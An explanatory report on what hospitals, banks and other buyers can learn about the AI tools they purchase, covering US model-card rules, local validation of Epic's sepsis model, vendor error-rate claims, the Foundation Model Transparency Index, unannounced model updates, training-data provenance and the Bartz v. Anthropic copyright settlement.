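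In the letter to HHS, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, quoted and disputed ONC's four reasons for dropping the source attributes. First, ONC said that most clinicians lacked the time or training to use the cards, and that it knew of no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened one. Second, it said that no research showed the cards had helped hospitals evaluate AI. Third, it said that technology companies outside the programme could sell similar products without a card, which certified developers considered unfair. Fourth, it said that removing the requirement would encourage innovation.

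Bonta answered with evidence from the California Department of Justice's inquiry into hospital algorithms, which began in August 2022. Many hospitals had told the department that they relied on the vendor's own assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased. They generally had little insight into how vendors built their models, and said that important information was proprietary. Some had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this reduced bias. Bonta also cited a survey of members of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group that includes health systems and technology companies. About 90% of the more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important.

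Neither side had measured whether the cards changed what hospitals bought. CHAI's survey is weak evidence, because people readily say that transparency is important and CHAI's members had joined a group devoted to responsible AI. ONC's point about missing research is also weak, because the cards had been compulsory for less than a year when it proposed to drop them, too little time for most researchers to design, run and publish a study.

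ONC's best evidence was about clinicians, who may not be the main readers of model cards. A nurse on a night shift has no reason to study a model's training data. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the final rule, reports that a large majority of public comments opposed removing the cards. Some commenters argued that the real readers were the hospital's purchasing, governance and safety staff. WEDI, an industry group for electronic health data, also opposed changing the decision support requirements, according to TechTarget. The EHR Association (2026), which represents record-software vendors, welcomed the final rule in a general statement that did not mention model cards.

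One of Bonta's examples shows how a committee might have used a card. Hospitals and insurers nationwide used an algorithm to pick patients for extra care, and a 2019 study in *Science* found that it was far less likely to pick Black patients. The algorithm used predicted health costs as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally ill white patients. If a card had described the output as predicted spending, a careful reader would have had reason to object, even without access to the model.

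In the final rule, ONC repeated that clinicians rarely opened the cards and that compliance costs discouraged investment. According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC also said that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. HHS estimates that HTI-5 as a whole will save $1.55 billion, or about $108 million a year. HHS's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), predicts that lower barriers will increase competition and give hospitals more choice.

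The certification programme keeps its privacy, security, usability and quality management requirements, as Pennic notes. But many decision support tools are not devices, so the FDA doesn't review them, and the nondiscrimination rule is the main federal protection left. It requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision support tools use factors such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. The card was a convenient way for hospitals to meet this duty, because the developer had to list such factors.

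State law may also apply. Bonta warns in his letter that a provider could violate California law by using generative AI to draft patient notes that contain wrong or misleading information. A bad note would then expose the hospital to more liability than its federal duties suggest.

A hospital can still require the 31 attributes in its purchase contract, with a new set for every model update, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. Saving copies of the existing cards before 28 December would also be sensible. A large hospital system can probably insist on such a clause, but a rural hospital probably has less bargaining power, much like a small bank that can no longer point to a regulator's checklist.

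### Testing the tool on the hospital's own patients

Even a complete card describes how a tool performed somewhere else. Results from elsewhere can mislead, and the best-known demonstration is a study of Epic's sepsis model, which Epic had developed on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The model regularly scored each inpatient, and a hospital could choose the score at which staff got an alert.

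*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the sepsis model on records of 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, from December 2018 to October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these hospitalisations, and the study compared those cases with the model's scores.

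Accuracy here is the chance that Epic's sepsis model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. Epic's documents reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but the result at Michigan was 0.63.

At an alert threshold in the range Epic recommended, the model would have flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, of which 843 involved sepsis. Staff would have investigated about eight patients for every real case they found, and the model would still have missed 1,709 cases, or two-thirds of them. Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to local patients, as a hospital should do before using it. The objection is fair, since tuning might have improved the results, but it also implies that hospitals could not rely on the advertised accuracy without tuning.

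Epic later changed its sepsis model, Casey Ross reported in STAT in 2022 (*Epic Overhauls Popular Sepsis Algorithm Criticized for Faulty Alarms*). The company adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and made the model depend less on whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics. It also began advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before clinical use.

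The antibiotics mattered because a model can look accurate if its scores reflect doctors' existing worries. Kamran and colleagues (2024) tested this on more records from Michigan in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. The Epic model did no better than chance when they counted only the scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, which is when a doctor would most want an alert.

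The Michigan results are old and shouldn't be used to judge Epic's current products, but the method is still useful. A hospital can run a new predictive tool for a few months with the scores hidden from staff, then compare the scores with what happened to the patients. It should decide beforehand what counts as a case and how early a warning must come to be helpful.

An AI note writer needs a different test, because no later event shows whether a note was right. Clinicians have to compare a sample of drafts with the recordings and count omissions separately from inventions. The sample should include noisy wards, strong accents and conversations through an interpreter. After launch, the hospital can track how much clinicians edit the drafts, although a fall in editing is as ambiguous as it was for the bank's loan officers.

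Records of human review can reveal possible problems with an AI system. In a Medicare pilot, AI vendors help decide whether the programme should pay for certain treatments before patients receive them. Nonalgorithmic describes documents from the first months in Texas, obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians then approved more than half of the rest, raising the total to 84%. Some of those cases may simply have needed human judgement, but without the record nobody could have asked whether the AI should have approved them.

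### How many hospitals test

Many hospitals don't test the AI they buy. *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed a 2023 American Hospital Association survey answered by 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, and 79% of those got models from the developer of their record software. Of the hospitals that used models, 61% had checked models for accuracy on data from their own health system, and only 44% had checked for bias in this way.

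Hospitals were more likely to evaluate models locally if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger health system or built some models themselves. Poorer independent hospitals were therefore more likely to depend on the vendor's figures, even though their patients may well differ from those at the large centres where developers often get their data.

ONC's analysis of the 2024 survey was more encouraging. About four in five hospitals that used predictive AI reported evaluating it for accuracy, and about three in four for bias. Some of the increase could come from differences in how the two analyses counted partial testing. Both also rely on self-reports, and a hospital could answer yes after a study like the one at Michigan or after a few hours of checking results in a spreadsheet. The questions were about predictive models, so the answers provide little evidence about AI tools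 that write clinical notes.

After a broad request for information on AI, HHS officials said in June 2026 that health organisations wanted government help with governance and with evaluating AI tools (Olsen, 2026, *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*). Four months later, ONC finalised the removal of the card.

### One severe error in 100,000

A hospital that can't test a product has to decide whether to believe the vendor's numbers. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold generative AI that summarised patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff, and at least four large Texas hospitals used it. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000, where a hallucination is a statement the model made up.

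The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated and alleged that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and settled in September 2024 without paying a penalty. It agreed that if it advertised such figures, it would either explain what they meant and how it had calculated them or have an independent auditor support them. It also had to tell customers about known harmful uses of its products. Bonta's letter to HHS cites the case as an example of a developer that made false claims, but the settlement did not establish that the figures were false, and no court ruled on them.

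Such a claim is hard to support. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 100,000 notes contains a severe error, a reviewer would have to check about 300,000 notes and find none. At five minutes per note, that would take a clinician 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work. If the reviewer found one severe error, the number of notes needed would rise to about 470,000. If reviewers miss half of the severe errors, they need to check 600,000 notes even if they find none.

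A vendor can save time by having a second AI model screen the notes and sending only the suspicious ones to a clinician. But people still have to read notes that the second model passed to find out how many severe errors it misses. "Severe" also needs a definition. A dropped "no" before "history of seizures" might be severe for a patient about to receive a drug that can trigger seizures, but trivial for someone with a broken toe. Because this error is an omission, it might not be included in a hallucination rate.

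A hospital can check a more modest claim. If it reviews 300 notes and finds no severe errors, that suggests a rate below 1%, as with the bank's 300 loan files. But a hospital that produces 1,000 notes a day could still have up to ten severe errors a day, compared with one every hundred days at the rate Pieces advertised. Only the vendor, or many hospitals pooling their results, will see enough notes to tell products with these error rates apart.

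### Guidance from the Joint Commission

The Joint Commission, a private organisation that accredits most American hospitals, has more influence over their daily routines than most regulators. In September 2025 it published guidance with CHAI on the responsible use of AI in health care. The guidance recommends that hospitals set up formal governance for AI, train staff, protect patients' data and tell patients when AI plays a part in their care. It also recommends that hospitals assess each tool for risk and bias, monitor it after launch, and report AI-related safety events confidentially to an outside body so that other hospitals can learn from them.

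The guidance advises hospitals that are buying a tool to ask the vendor how it tested the tool and whether the test patients resembled the hospital's own. It also suggests that the contract specify who will monitor the tool and how the vendor will announce changes. CHAI also has its own voluntary model card, which 36 health systems had adopted in 2025, according to the California Department of Justice. CHAI's members include both companies that sell AI and hospitals that buy it, which helps make the documents practical but gives vendors a say in what their customers ask.

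The guidance is voluntary, and hospitals don't need to follow it to be accredited. The Joint Commission and CHAI said that detailed playbooks would follow, and then a voluntary certification based on them. URAC, another health care accreditor, launched an AI accreditation in 2025 with separate tracks for organisations that develop AI and those that use it. Under either scheme, a hospital's certificate would cover how it chooses and supervises its tools. A developer's URAC accreditation is more useful to a buyer, but it also mainly covers the company's processes, so the hospital would still need to check some notes against the recordings.

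## How much do vendors disclose about their models?

A buyer that can't inspect a language model's inner workings depends on what its developer chooses to reveal. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities began in 2023, is the fullest measure of what developers make public. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that companies can build products on, such as the one behind the bank's loan-file assistant.

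The latest edition is from December 2025, and developers have since replaced many of the models it covers. For example, it scored Anthropic on Claude 4, but by November 2026 the company was selling Claude Fable 5.2, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026). The scores are so better evidence of how much companies usually disclose than of what their current documents contain.

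### A hundred yes-or-no questions

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators worth one point each. Thirty-four indicators concern how the company made the model, including its training data, computing power and cost. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its size, its test results and how the company released it. The last 36 concern what happens after release, such as how many people use the model and how the company handles misuse. A company earns each point by making the information public, even if it is unflattering. Two researchers scored each item separately, agreed on 89.4% of the items and settled the rest by discussion.

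The researchers asked 23 companies to write reports on themselves, and seven agreed. The researchers wrote reports on six more companies from public sources, with help from an AI agent. All 13 companies could then dispute their draft scores or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

The final average was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024, but much of the fall came from changes to the index. The researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged, adapted 36 others, often making them stricter, and added 55 new ones. They also added four companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI), which averaged only 21.5. The nine companies scored in both years lost about five or six points on average. Some of them had become more secretive. For example, OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power, and AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training data.

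| Company | Score | Business model | Who wrote the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Enterprise | Company |
| Writer | 72 | Enterprise | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Enterprise | Company |
| Anthropic | 46 | Both | Researchers |
| Google | 41 | Both | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | Enterprise | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | Both | Company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Both | Researchers |
| Meta | 31 | Consumer | Company |
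| Alibaba | 26 | Both | Researchers |
| Mistral | 18 | Both | Researchers |
| Midjourney | 14 | Consumer | Researchers |
| xAI | 14 | Both | Researchers |

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, and all five scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little reason to aim for a very high one.

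### Does selling to enterprises make a company open?

The four enterprise-focused companies averaged 68, compared with 30 for companies that sell to both markets and about 23 for the two consumer companies. One possible explanation is that demanding customers make vendors more open. Wan and colleagues suggest a version of this, in which companies that build on a model take on some of its risks and so have more use for details about it than consumers do. If demanding customers do have this effect, banks and hospitals might be able to push frontier developers to disclose more about catastrophic risk too.

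The pattern is probably not pure luck. If business model had nothing to do with the scores, the chance that the top three companies would all come from this group of four would be 4 in 286, or about 1.4%. But the pattern depends on three companies, because the fourth, Amazon, scored slightly below the average of all 13. The researchers also counted a company as enterprise-focused if it offered software developers access to its main model but had no consumer app on Google's app store, which is a rough way to identify its customers.

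The index's 2023 scores are a problem for the theory that enterprise customers make vendors more open. Amazon scored 12 and AI21 scored 25, while Meta, now classed as a consumer company, scored 54.

Selection may also inflate the enterprise average. Microsoft, Cohere and Nvidia, which all sell to businesses, declined to take part. An unnamed company that declined told the researchers that this kind of transparency was inappropriate for enterprise-focused companies. A separate scorecard, in *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), rated nine developers on how well they document changes to their models. Cohere earned the highest share of the available points, 63%, but AI21 was second to last with 34%.

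All four enterprise-focused companies wrote their own reports, which helps because a company can publish facts that outsiders can't find. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and the others averaged 25. This explains only part of the enterprise companies' lead, because within that group of seven they averaged 68, while Google, Meta and OpenAI averaged 36.

IBM and Writer may also disclose more because they have less to hide. IBM put the cost of its Granite model with 8 billion weights at about $10 million, and Writer put the cost of its model at $7–8 million. Frontier models cost far more, and the details of how they are made are worth more to a rival. Google told the researchers that publishing its computing figures could expose trade secrets. IBM also earned five points by explaining that it doesn't train on customers' prompts and hadn't commissioned any new data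 from people. A company that trains on prompts and commissions data has to disclose much more to earn the same points.

Enterprise customers probably reward good documentation, and IBM advertises Granite's documentation to them. But the scores don't show that customers can get the same openness from a company with valuable secrets. Amazon is the closest test, because it is a large frontier developer that the researchers class as enterprise-focused. It disclosed about as much as Google.

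### Granite and Claude, item by item

The reports behind the index show what a buyer can learn about two very different models. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM's answers are mostly about Granite 3. The answers in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* draw heavily on the system card for Claude 4. A system card is like a model card but covers a whole AI system, and frontier developers' system cards are usually much longer than model cards.

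| What a buyer might ask | IBM's Granite | Anthropic's Claude 4 |
|---|---|---|
| What data did it learn from? | Named datasets and licensors, with shares by subject | A general description |
| How big is it, and how does it work? | Published | Withheld |
| Can the buyer keep a copy? | Yes, the weights are free to download | No |
| What did training take? | 768 chips, 120 days | Withheld |
| Can outsiders repeat the ability tests? | Yes, with public software | Only roughly, because the exact setup is missing |
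| Did test questions leak into training? | Not measured | Not disclosed |
| Which dangers did the developer test for? | Seven, such as discrimination, violence and leaks of personal data | Several, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy |
| Who else tested it before release? | Two security companies, paid by IBM | US and UK government institutes |

Granite's documentation is more useful to a bank's validator. IBM estimates that 40% of the documents it collected, before adjusting the mixture for training, were about finance and business and 6% were about health. The validator can read how the model works, which gives her material for the conceptual soundness part of her review. She can also keep her own copy of the weights, so that the model she tested is the one the bank runs.

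None of this covers how often Granite misreads a self-employed applicant's tax return, so she still needs her 300 old loan files. She should also be wary of either company's ability scores, because a model that saw the test questions in training can score well without being good at the task. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed this overlap between training data and test questions. Developers can also get such details wrong at first. Anthropic (2025) corrected its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 after misreporting which parts of a public reasoning test the model had trained on. The published scores came from questions it had not trained on. A careful validator would save a dated copy of any card she relies on.

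Claude's system card has much more about dangerous capabilities. In one trial, Anthropic gave people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. IBM's seven risk categories include nothing specific to biology, cyberattacks or loss of control. That omission is easier to defend for a model as small as Granite, which is probably much less dangerous than a frontier model.

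IBM's rule for releasing a model is also crude. It requires an average of at least 0.8 across the seven categories on a safety test called AttaQ, where higher is safer. A model could score 0.87 in six categories and 0.40 in the seventh and still pass. (Granite itself scored between 0.81 and 0.87 in every category.)

Despite this, IBM earned all five of the index's points for disclosure about risks, while Anthropic earned three. Companies earn these points by listing the risks they considered and publishing the results, but the list doesn't have to include the worst risks. A high score is useful to a validator who wants documentation but is poor evidence that a company has looked for catastrophic dangers.

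According to Abraham and Bucknall, the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 is more than 200 pages long. For some dangerous capabilities, Anthropic reports the highest score from several internal versions of the model, including some with their safeguards removed. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst that the model could do, but that score doesn't describe the version that a bank receives.

### What customers and regulators see

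The index counts only public information. Developers also give confidential documents, such as SOC 2 reports, to customers and other information to regulators, so a low score doesn't prove that a company tells its customers little. Confidential disclosure can be franker because rivals and opposing lawyers don't see it. But other researchers can't check it, and small customers may not get it. A developer can also show an outside reviewer material that it keeps from the public. Anthropic, for example, shared both the redacted and the unredacted drafts of its report for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

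The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them for regulators and for "downstream providers", the companies that build the models into their own AI systems. Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which includes a Model Documentation Form. The form sorts the information by recipient, so a developer can keep one record and give each recipient the parts meant for it.

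Under the Act, developers should tell downstream providers what tasks a model is intended for, which uses are forbidden, how the model is built, and the type and source of its training data. Regulators can also ask for details such as the computing power and energy used in training. Because the Act protects trade secrets, downstream providers are unlikely to get full details of how a model was made.

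The vendor of the loan-file assistant is a downstream provider. A bank that buys the finished assistant generally isn't one, so it has to ask the vendor to pass on the information. The bank would probably be a downstream provider if it built its own assistant on the developer's model.

Seven of the 13 companies in the index had signed the whole Code by December 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer. Mistral earned no points for public disclosure about how it made its model, but it has committed to giving some of that information to companies that build on the model. AI21, which had the third-highest score, had not signed.

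Some buyers have begun to use the Code as a checklist. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, assesses models' documentation against the Code's requirements. It notes that missing documentation shifts the job of assessing risk from the developer to the institution that adopts the model.

### When the model changes without notice

A developer can change a rented model without changing its name. Developers often let customers request a model by an alias, a general name that points to whichever version the developer currently recommends. The alternative is a snapshot, a fixed version with its own identifier. DeepSeek made ten documented releases in the 19 months from May 2024, and customers who requested "deepseek-chat" got a series of different models under that name.

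Abraham and Bucknall used public documents and standard model access to check how nine developers identify model versions and disclose changes. All nine offered versioned identifiers, but only five documented how to keep an application on one snapshot, and only two published a list showing which snapshot each alias currently points to. Two flagged safety-relevant changes in their release notes. One researcher scored the developers and the other checked the evidence, so individual scores might be debatable, but the overall pattern is clear.

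An unannounced change can void the bank's validation because the evidence concerns a model the bank no longer uses. Suppose the validator found no errors in her 300 files, and the developer then switches the alias to a version that misreads 5% of self-employed applicants' returns. If the bank handles 1,000 applications a month, 80 of them from self-employed people, it can expect about four wrong income figures before its next monthly test. That test might also miss the problem, because only 24 of the 300 files are from self-employed applicants and the new version has a 29% chance of reading all 24 correctly.

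Choosing a snapshot prevents this switch, but the developer or cloud host can still change the software around the model. Either might add a content filter, rewrite standing instructions or store the model's weights less precisely to save money. Abraham and Bucknall found that Microsoft's Azure service applied a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service did not. A hospital that tested a note-writing tool on OpenAI's service and then ran it on Azure might find that the filter blocked notes about self-harm.

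A model's retirement date can also differ between providers. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's cloud platform listed it until 10 September. The bank therefore needs notice from the company that runs the model for it.

IBM gives customers at least 90 days' notice before retiring a Granite model from its own platform. Amazon told the index's researchers in 2024 that it would notify customers of new versions and give them time to move. In 2025, Amazon told them it didn't publicly disclose how it handled versions of its Nova models, although its cloud platform labeled each model's lifecycle stage.

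A good contract would fix the snapshot, list the other changes that require notice, and keep the old version running long enough for the bank to validate the new one. It should also explicitly allow the bank to test the model. Six of the nine developers had public terms that restricted benchmarking, either directly or through broader bans on competitive use. The developers probably didn't intend these terms to cover a bank's validation, but comparing the model with a rival product could lead to a dispute.

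Advance notice isn't always desirable. If a developer discovers that people are getting around its safeguards against biological weapons, it should fix those safeguards at once, and announcing the fix beforehand could help attackers. Abraham and Bucknall propose that developers log such changes and disclose them within a fixed period, which would let the bank know when to retest without delaying the fix.

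The public also has an interest in knowing which version is running, but none of the nine developers gave outsiders a way to confirm that they were using the model described in the published safety tests. At least one company, Replicate, has partly solved this technical problem. It hosts other developers' models and labels each version with a code calculated from its contents, so a tester can later check that the version hasn't changed. Unless a frontier developer offers something similar, readers of its system card have to trust that the safeguards described there are still in place.

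## What can a vendor show about training data and customer data?

Vendor questionnaires often group two questions under the heading of data. The bank's lawyers want to know where the model's training data came from, because the developer may have copied some of it unlawfully. Its privacy officer wants to know what happens to the tax returns that the loan-file assistant reads. A vendor can truthfully answer "we never train on your data" without revealing anything about the books, websites and code the model was trained on.

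### A provenance record, field by field

Data provenance is the documented origin, licence and handling of data. The Data & Trust Alliance, a non-profit consortium of large companies, has tried to give these records a common format. Its *Data Provenance Standards* (2023) proposed eight kinds of information that should accompany a dataset, and a unique ID so that the record can stay with the data when it changes hands.

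Suppose a developer wants to buy a million posts from a personal-finance forum through a data broker. The source field should name both the forum and the broker. The legal rights field should give the licence, but the broker can only pass on rights it has, and the forum's members may still own what they wrote. The date also matters, because the forum may have allowed copying in 2019 and banned it in 2024, and posts from 2019 describe old tax rules.

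For personal data, the record should also cover consent. Version 1.0.0 of the standards refined how a record presents the wording people saw when a company collected their data, according to CMS Critic. The wording matters because a forum member who agreed in 2015 to help "improve our services" probably didn't expect their data to be used for language models.

Lineage is what has happened to the data since its creation. The broker might have deleted usernames, and the developer might have removed duplicates and abusive posts. The standards have no separate field for filtering, so a reader would look for it under lineage. The record of filtering is useful only if it names the filter and gives the amount removed. Bobbit's *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI* adds practical details, such as where a company stores and processes the data and how confidential it is.

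IBM puts datasets through a clearance review that sets controls, documents lineage and limits reuse. Its *Optimizing data governance with the Data & Trust Alliance Data Provenance Standards* (2024) describes a trial of the standards, which IBM helped write. Staff with different levels of experience filled in records for IBM's own data, licensed data, and data containing hate speech or explicit material, and IBM's AI ethics teams then checked the records. Most of the difficulties came from unclear definitions in the standards.

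One of these definitions, that of anonymised data, depends on which country's law applies. A draft included a question about whether the data was anonymised, and IBM recommended asking instead for the name of the tool that had protected people's privacy. That question is also better for a buyer, because an engineer can answer it without giving a legal opinion and somebody else can check the answer.

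IBM reported faster reviews and early signs of better data, but it gave no figures and acknowledged that other changes at the company had contributed. Its case study is better evidence of the underlying problem, which is that public provenance information can be wrong or missing, and IBM's staff then have to track down the details by hand.

A list of sources also doesn't show what the vendor removed before training. In its 2023 technical paper on the first Granite models, IBM described removing duplicates, scoring documents for quality and abusive language, and dropping web addresses on a blocklist. It started with 6.48 terabytes of data and ended with 2.07. Some of the difference was probably file formatting, but a list of the original sources would still give a reader a poor idea of what Granite learned from.

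The format is becoming an official standard. OASIS, a standards body, took over the Alliance's work in March 2025 with support from companies including Cisco, IBM and Microsoft. Its committee published a draft on 7 May 2026 and took comments until 12 June, according to OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026). A separate international standard on data provenance, ISO/IEC 5181, had reached its final draft by July. A bank can already copy the field names into a contract, but a completed form is only the supplier's own account.

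### Why the records are unreliable

In an audit first released in 2023, Shayne Longpre and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers and lawyers, traced more than 1,800 text datasets back to their creators. Developers mostly used these datasets for fine-tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. On popular hosting sites, more than 70% of the datasets had no stated licence. When the sites did state a licence, it was wrong more than half the time, often because it was more permissive than the creator's.

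Such errors are easy to make. A university team might release a set of questions and answers for non-commercial research. Someone else combines it with thirty other sets, uploads the collection and picks a single licence from a menu. A developer who downloads the collection sees a licence that allows commercial use and records it in good faith. The developer's record then matches the hosting site, even though the university team released its set only for non-commercial research.

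Permissions can also change after collection. In a 2024 follow-up, *Consent in Crisis*, the Initiative examined 14,000 web domains that supply common training datasets. Within about a year, website owners had used their sites' instruction files for web crawlers to restrict roughly 5% of the text in one large dataset, and over 28% of the text from its most important, actively maintained sources. A record needs a collection date to show whether the developer copied a page before or after its owner objected.

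### What developers now have to publish

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025. Developers have to name the large public datasets they used and list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, measured by the amount of content. They also have to disclose whether they trained on data from users of their own services, which is relevant to the privacy officer's question.

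Much of the template requires less detail. A developer has to disclose that it licensed data commercially but doesn't have to name the licensors. It reports the amount of text in one of three bands, and the middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). Two developers could report the same band even if one used thousands of times as much text as the other. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 don't need a summary until August 2027.

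California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers that offer generative AI to Californians to post documentation about their training data on their websites. According to LawAI, they must disclose details including the data's sources, approximate size and purpose. The law requires "high-level" information without defining the term and has no compliance mechanism, according to Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025).

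The law firm Davis+Gilbert noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published documentation by the deadline. According to Goodwin (2026), OpenAI's is a short summary that touches on each of the law's 12 categories, while Anthropic's is more structured. Neither document would help much with the forum posts. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic gave broad descriptions and left out details of particular datasets. IBM's voluntary list of named datasets for Granite is much fuller than either company's documentation.

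xAI sued California over the law, arguing among other things that it forces companies to give up trade secrets. A federal judge refused to block enforcement, according to AI CERTs' *California's Data Transparency Law*. LawAI expects companies to raise similar arguments against future AI transparency laws, so the case could matter beyond copyright.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

A lawsuit by three authors gave developers a stronger reason to keep good records than either law did. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), written by Judge William Alsup, describes how Anthropic built a library of books. In 2021 and 2022, Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate collections, including at least five million from Library Genesis and two million from the Pirate Library Mirror. From 2024 it also bought millions of printed books, cut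 off the bindings and scanned the pages.

Alsup ruled that training language models on the books was fair use, an exception to copyright, because it was "exceedingly transformative" and the authors had not alleged that Claude gave users copies of their work. He ruled that scanning the purchased books was also fair use, since each digital copy replaced a paper one. Downloading pirated copies to keep in a permanent library was not fair use, and buying the same book later did not cancel the infringement.

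The source of each copy therefore mattered. Anthropic had five pirated copies of Andrea Bartz's novel *The Herd* and had also scanned a printed one. A training record that listed only the title would not have shown which copy Anthropic used, so the record would also have needed to link each file to an invoice or a download.

Alsup held gaps in the records against Anthropic as well, because the company had to prove fair use. It had withdrawn a spreadsheet showing which data went into which models, and it said it could not count all the copies it had made. Alsup declined to approve copies made for purposes other than training, noting that hundreds of engineers could use the library, which had no internal controls on access.

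Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion before a trial on the pirated copies. The settlement covers 482,460 works, at about $3,000 each before fees. Damages would have totaled about $362 million at the legal minimum for ordinary infringement, $750 per work, and about $72 billion at the maximum for wilful infringement, $150,000 per work. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the files it had downloaded from the two pirate libraries, according to *$1.5B Anthropic Settlement Ends Authors’ Class Action Lawsuit*.

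The court approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. Under the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), authors gave up claims over Anthropic's past copying but kept any claims about Claude's output and about conduct from 25 August 2025 onwards. By September, Anthropic had paid $1.05 billion, and the only valid appeals concerned lawyers' fees, according to Bartz v. Anthropic class counsel's *Status Report* (2026).

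The first payments, about $2,203 per work, began reaching authors in late November, according to *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic's stock market listing that month made the last $450 million due within 30 days, according to *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (Entangled Text, 2026).

Because the case settled, no higher court reviewed Alsup's ruling on training. Two days after his order, Vince Chhabria, another judge in the same district, ruled for Meta in a similar case but suggested that authors could often win by showing that AI-written books would flood their market. A developer could still lose under that reasoning even if it had an invoice for every book.

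Keeping records can also hurt a developer in court. Internal messages about avoiding the "slog" of licensing helped the authors' case, and a careful log of pirated downloads would have helped it too. Some companies may decide to write less down, but Alsup's treatment of the gaps in the records makes that risky for a developer that later has to prove fair use.

The loan-file bank faces only a modest immediate risk, because vendors often indemnify business customers against copyright claims and the settlement didn't require Anthropic to withdraw Claude. But regulators have gone further in other cases. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete face-recognition models it had built from users' photos without proper consent. The bank should ask what would happen to its service if the developer had to withdraw the model.

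### What happens to the bank's own files

The major developers promise not to train on business customers' data by default, but they often treat consumers differently. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking consumer users to choose whether it could train on their chats, and it extended storage to five years for those who agreed. The terms for its business services didn't change. A vendor's promise to a bank, like its privacy contract with a hospital, doesn't cover an employee's personal account.

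A developer's promise not to train on customer data may still allow its staff to read conversations when investigating abuse, or let the company use feedback that a loan officer submits with a thumbs-down button. The promise also doesn't bind the application vendor, which might want to use loan officers' corrections to improve its own software, so the bank needs the same restriction from both companies.

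A retention period is the time a company keeps data before deleting it. In 2025, OpenAI normally kept the inputs and outputs of its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models, for up to 30 days to check for misuse. The application vendor might keep a tax return it sent through the API until the bank closes its account, and a backup could last longer, so the bank's actual retention period is the longest of these.

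Under a zero-retention agreement, the developer processes a request and doesn't store the text afterwards. Developers usually have to approve these agreements, and features that depend on stored files may not qualify. A hospital has good reason to want one, since nobody can steal text the developer didn't keep. But zero retention also removes evidence that could reveal misuse. If someone spreads a dangerous biology project over fifty innocent-looking requests, a filter that checks each request separately could miss the pattern, while an investigator with a month of logs might see it.

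Buyers also ask for regional processing, which can mean several things. Some cloud services store data in a chosen region but send prompts to whichever data centre has spare capacity. Microsoft's Azure, for example, sells regional deployments and "global" ones, which may process a prompt in any region where Azure runs the model. A European bank should ask where the vendor stores its files, where the model runs and where support staff can log in from. Even if the answer to all three is Europe, the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities require a US company to hand over data it holds abroad.

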